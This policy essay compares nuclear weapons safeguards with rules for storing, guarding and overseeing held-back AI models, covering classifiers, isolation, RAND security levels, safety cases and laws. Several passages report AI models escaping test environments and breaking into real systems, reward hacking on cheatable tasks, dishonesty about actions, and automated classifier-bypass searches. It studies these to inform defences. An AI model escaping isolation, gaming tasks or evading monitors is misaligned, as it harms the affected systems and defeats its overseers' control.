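Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence stable, including an unmistakable event to respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ. They say MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and so needs neither certain retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. A held-back model used as a threat differs from both:

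| | Nuclear retaliation | Held-back cyber model | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the owner acts | After an attack | At any time | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What a rival can count | Missiles, bombers and submarines | Very little | Data centres and chips, but not algorithms |
| How long the threat lasts | Decades | Probably months | Until the rival protects or disperses its projects |
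| What use reveals | Little that the victim can repair | Flaws that the victim can repair | Weak points that the victim can protect |

The three arrangements are most alike in their dangers. Each requires people to keep harmful tools ready, and each can turn an accident or a false reading into a reason to attack. The comparison is weaker for the benefit. A submarine that survives an attack can still retaliate, so neither side gains by striking first. A cyber model doesn't offer that assurance, because its owner can't know which software flaws will still be unpatched when it needs them. A threat of sabotage doesn't either, because its purpose is to act early.

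*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents a more hopeful view of sabotage, arguing that deterrence could be stable if each side can see the other's projects well and damage them reliably, and that governments could improve both abilities. MIRI would put the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. States would then give up some of the benefits of advanced AI to avoid the danger.

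Two proposals from RAND analysts would reduce the need for threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country resilient enough to deter conflict over AI without disrupting its own progress. It is modeled on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. The case for resilience is close to Wohlstetter's argument that a force able to survive an attack gives its owner time to check an alarm. Some of the work, such as repairing software and preparing backups, would help even if superintelligence never arrived, but nobody knows whether resilience would be enough against a rival that had superintelligence.

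## Rules for storing and using held-back AI models

Someone has to store a held-back model, decide who may run it, and notice when something goes wrong, whether a developer is withholding it for safety or a state wants it as a deterrent. Nuclear states developed rules for these tasks over decades, often after an accident, and AI developers now use versions of most of them. The table lists the nearest AI counterpart to each nuclear measure, who required that counterpart in December 2026, and its main weakness.

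| Weapons measure | AI counterpart | Who requires it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on use | Filters that block dangerous requests | Developers, mainly for public versions | Testers switch them off, and a thief can leave them out |
| Two-person approval | Two people authorise access to the weights | Some developers | Nobody can approve every action of a working agent |
| Inventory | Records of every saved version and where it runs | Developers, partly as a goal for 2027 | Copying leaves the count unchanged |
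| Separate storage | Computers cut off from the internet | Developers, for training and hacking tests | A model has to run to be useful, and may find a way out |
| Staff screening | Background checks and fewer accounts with access | Developers | Automated programs have access too |
| Accident reporting | Reports to regulators | California, the EU, and New York from 2027 | The owner may not notice the accident |
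| Independent inspection | Outside testers and auditors | Mostly voluntary promises | Developers largely choose what outsiders see |
| Destruction | Deleting the weights | No general rule | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |

### Locks, approvals and isolation

The usual lock on an AI model is a **classifier**, a second program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Unlike the lock on a nuclear weapon, which only checks whether a code is correct, a classifier has to judge ordinary language, so people can look for wordings that get past it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes an automated system that searches for such wordings. It attacked three generations of the company's classifiers for biological weapons questions and beat the best outside attacker in 23 of 24 comparisons, taking a day or two where people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic can use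 the results to repair its classifiers, but others could build such a system too. A thief who copies the model's weights doesn't need one, because he can run the model without the classifier.

A safeguard also gives no protection while it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. If Blair was right that the missile code was eight zeros, the Air Force's lock was effectively off too.

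Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its most sensitive model weights. This is practical because few people need the weights. Requiring two people to approve everything the model does would be impractical, since a working agent can take thousands of steps. The second approver is then usually another program. If that program runs on a similar model, a common-cause failure is possible, in which both miss the same problem.

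Weapons inventories have a partial counterpart in AI. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The check could expose a swapped or altered model, as a serial number check might have exposed the wrong missiles at Minot, but it can't detect a copy running on somebody else's computers.

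Encrypting a model's weights and storing the key elsewhere is the closest equivalent to keeping a warhead's core and explosive apart, but the model cannot be used while encrypted. A model in use can instead run on computers cut off from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security and was measuring how much this slowed people down. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon but had put little effort into the accompanying physical security.

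### Staff, inspection and destruction

Governments can refuse nuclear work to anyone who fails screening. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers it unworkable to require security clearances for everyone at the leading American AI companies, because too many essential employees are not citizens. He would rather limit who can access the model weights. Anthropic has partly done this by reducing the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to the systems that store its weights.

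Accident reporting works only if the owner notices the accident. At Minot, the owner took more than 36 hours to notice. The first of the break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar. The office doubts that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the break-ins without the review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted. That is a critic's inference, but Anthropic concedes that its monitoring had neglected tests, especially those run by outside companies.

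Outside inspection is also patchy. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the institute IAPS, calls the testing of internal models "voluntary and uneven". The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with developers, but these seem to cover only models meant for release. If so, the government would not test a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

The White House Accord of 29 September may change this a little. Six companies promised internal controls, a team to check them and an independent outside auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Accord is voluntary and one page long,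 so its effect depends largely on what the auditors are allowed to examine.

Destruction is the chemical weapons measure that works least well for AI models. Inspectors can watch a gas shell go into a furnace and know it is gone. Deleting a model doesn't prove that no copies remain, and developers have reasons to keep the file. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about its actions and went ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, according to a newspaper report quoted in Zvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

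### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for weights in a report called *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level names the strongest attackers that the protection should stop, with a rough budget for a single operation:

| Level | Attackers | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders | $1 million |
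| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

Stuxnet reportedly cost around a billion dollars, which puts it at the top of the scale.

Developers make modest claims about the security of their models, and these claims are hard to compare. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes Google describing Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2", the second of RAND's security levels. Anthropic uses its own scale. In 2026 it aimed to protect its weights well against "most attackers", but said it could not promise a fixed level of protection as attackers adapt. When it introduced these measures in 2025, it said they were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers outside governments, which is closest to RAND's third level. Rosen and Covino judged in May 2026 that most leading developers were still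 vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. Outsiders can check little of this because companies withhold details that could help attackers. Anthropic, for example, removed passages from its public roadmap.

A state would want its model to deter rivals with strong intelligence services, which are the attackers at levels 4 and 5. Those rivals could get hold of a model protected only at level 2 or 3.

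AI Frontiers argues that level 5 would be prohibitively expensive for any one company, partly because isolated networks slow research and put off skilled staff. Brundage thinks developers can get much of the benefit more cheaply, since the weights are large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes. If a data centre limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, copying out two terabytes would take 200 days, but ordinary answers would still be short enough to get through. This kind of limit only protects against theft of the weights, so it would not have stopped the chat group that used Mythos through a contractor's account.

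### What developers require before internal use

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company tightened its rules for testing and training unreleased models. Anthropic had paused its hacking tests of unreleased models and the riskier parts of reinforcement learning. Before resuming, it added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. It had to adapt the version used in training so that models would not learn to evade it.

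Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- The model first tries to break out under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that every task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for another way to succeed.
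- The instructions say what the model must not do. They do not simply tell it that it has no internet access.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions throughout and can end the test.

The rules address known failures, including the apparently impossible tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face attack. Before Anthropic's models broke into real systems, testers had wrongly told them that they had no internet access, which may have encouraged the models to treat those systems as part of the simulation.

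Part of the remedy is to check the tasks used to train models. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To see the effect of such tasks, it deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones that rewarded cheating or could have done so. This model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, all of which were simulated by another AI model. The same model before that training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the systems were simulated, the experiment shows a tendency and not what would happen on a real network, but it is still a good reason to check the tasks. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, much as the guards at Y-12 did.

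In August OpenAI also required its strictest security for all work on its Astra models and on hacking, and much of that work stopped until staff could move it to better protected systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards.

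By November OpenAI had divided the development and use of a model into research, internal use and external use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. It also has teams of its strongest models attack the isolation. Internal use now counts as a deployment with its own review, which is an improvement on the July arrangements, though OpenAI's own committees oversee the decisions.

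### Safety cases

A **safety case** is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the method comes from other safety-critical industries. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star".

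The main claim in such a document might be that agents in a training run can't do serious harm outside the company. The supporting claims would be that the network has no route to the internet, that a monitor would catch an agent searching for one, and that staff would stop the run in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempted break-outs.

Like a fault tree, a safety case can miss failures that nobody thought of and safeguards that fail together. OpenAI had tested its isolation before the agents broke out in July, so a safety case written in June could have looked sound. A better one would have covered what would happen if the isolation failed, which would have shown that a monitor was missing.

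Evidence about a model also goes out of date sooner than evidence about a warhead, because the model changes during the training that the safety case is supposed to cover, while a strong link that survives a fire test will probably behave the same way next year. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave unexpectedly at each new level of capability. Zvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice.

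Under this plan, the developer still writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least make their cases comparable. OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. They would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies.

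### The law on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals most directly with held-back models. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

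However, the law sets no safety standard, and the summaries are confidential. The law also counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone is killed or injured. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so it would qualify only under another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

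Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory whether or not they sign. The code covers threats from insiders as well as outside attackers, and signatories are expected to report the theft of a model's weights within five days. The Act applies to models placed on the European market, so a model that never leaves an American company may fall outside it.

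Developers have some freedom in how they interpret these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* maps the company's practice to the Californian and European rules. It covers models in external use. It also covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. That wording could leave out other dangers of internal use, such as misuse by staff.

The United States has no comparable national law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory safety requirements.

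### The export order of June 2026

The federal government has acted without a statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for reviewing leading models. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the more heavily guarded Fable 5.

Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using the models. Anthropic shut off both models for its customers. The government acted after Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and said this unlocked the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

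On 26 June the government let a limited group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of these and future models.

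Export law was a poor fit. A Harvard Law Review blog essay explains that the Commerce Department itself does not count potential access to answers a model has not yet generated as a release of information. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold of danger.

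The order affected other developers too. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a scheme isn't really voluntary when the government has just shown what it can do to a company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the other side of American politics. Just Security had pointed out that compulsory licensing would need a statutory basis. The Center for American Progress still accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that this order may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to define that power and the courts to review its use.

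The review scheme is secret. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) says officials finished it in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that the public still did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says officials largely left out developers of open models when they previewed it. Outsiders can argue about whether a nuclear weapon meets the American limits on accidental detonation because those limits are public, but they cannot do this for an AI model while the rules are hidden.

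### Government custody and very strict security

In June the government controlled who could use Anthropic's models, but Anthropic kept the weights. Under government custody, an agency would hold the weights and decide who could run the model, as with nuclear weapons.

The best argument for custody is that companies are poorly placed to resist foreign intelligence services. AI Frontiers says no company can match the government's experience in doing so, but it calls for shared expertise, not custody. Brundage points to nuclear weapons as proof that something can be both secure and ready for use. He adds that achieving this took billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years, and that a decades-old weapon system is easier to guard than research that changes every week and depends on conversation.

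Government custody would replace one group of insiders with another, and the government's record is mixed. The NSA lost EternalBlue, the anthrax letters probably came from an Army laboratory, and the Air Force lost track of six warheads. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Government custody of held-back models would also concentrate power. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. Rival countries could not easily tell whether an intelligence agency was holding a model for safety or for attack, so custody could look like a deterrent even if nobody intended one.

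Very strict security reduces the number of people who can look for faults, wherever the weights are stored. The June order barred foreign employees from Anthropic's models, presumably including some who tested or guarded them. When OpenAI locked away the model behind the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators could no longer run it. Secrecy around nuclear weapons probably had a similar effect before the Drell panel's review.

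Brundage proposes guarding the weights very closely and leaving most other things fairly open, so that many people can query a model without being able to copy it. This would be enough for most outside testers. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more than its outputs, but they could run their analysis inside the data centre and take out only the results. Rosen and Covino suggest a small government-backed pilot to find out what running a model under such protection would cost.
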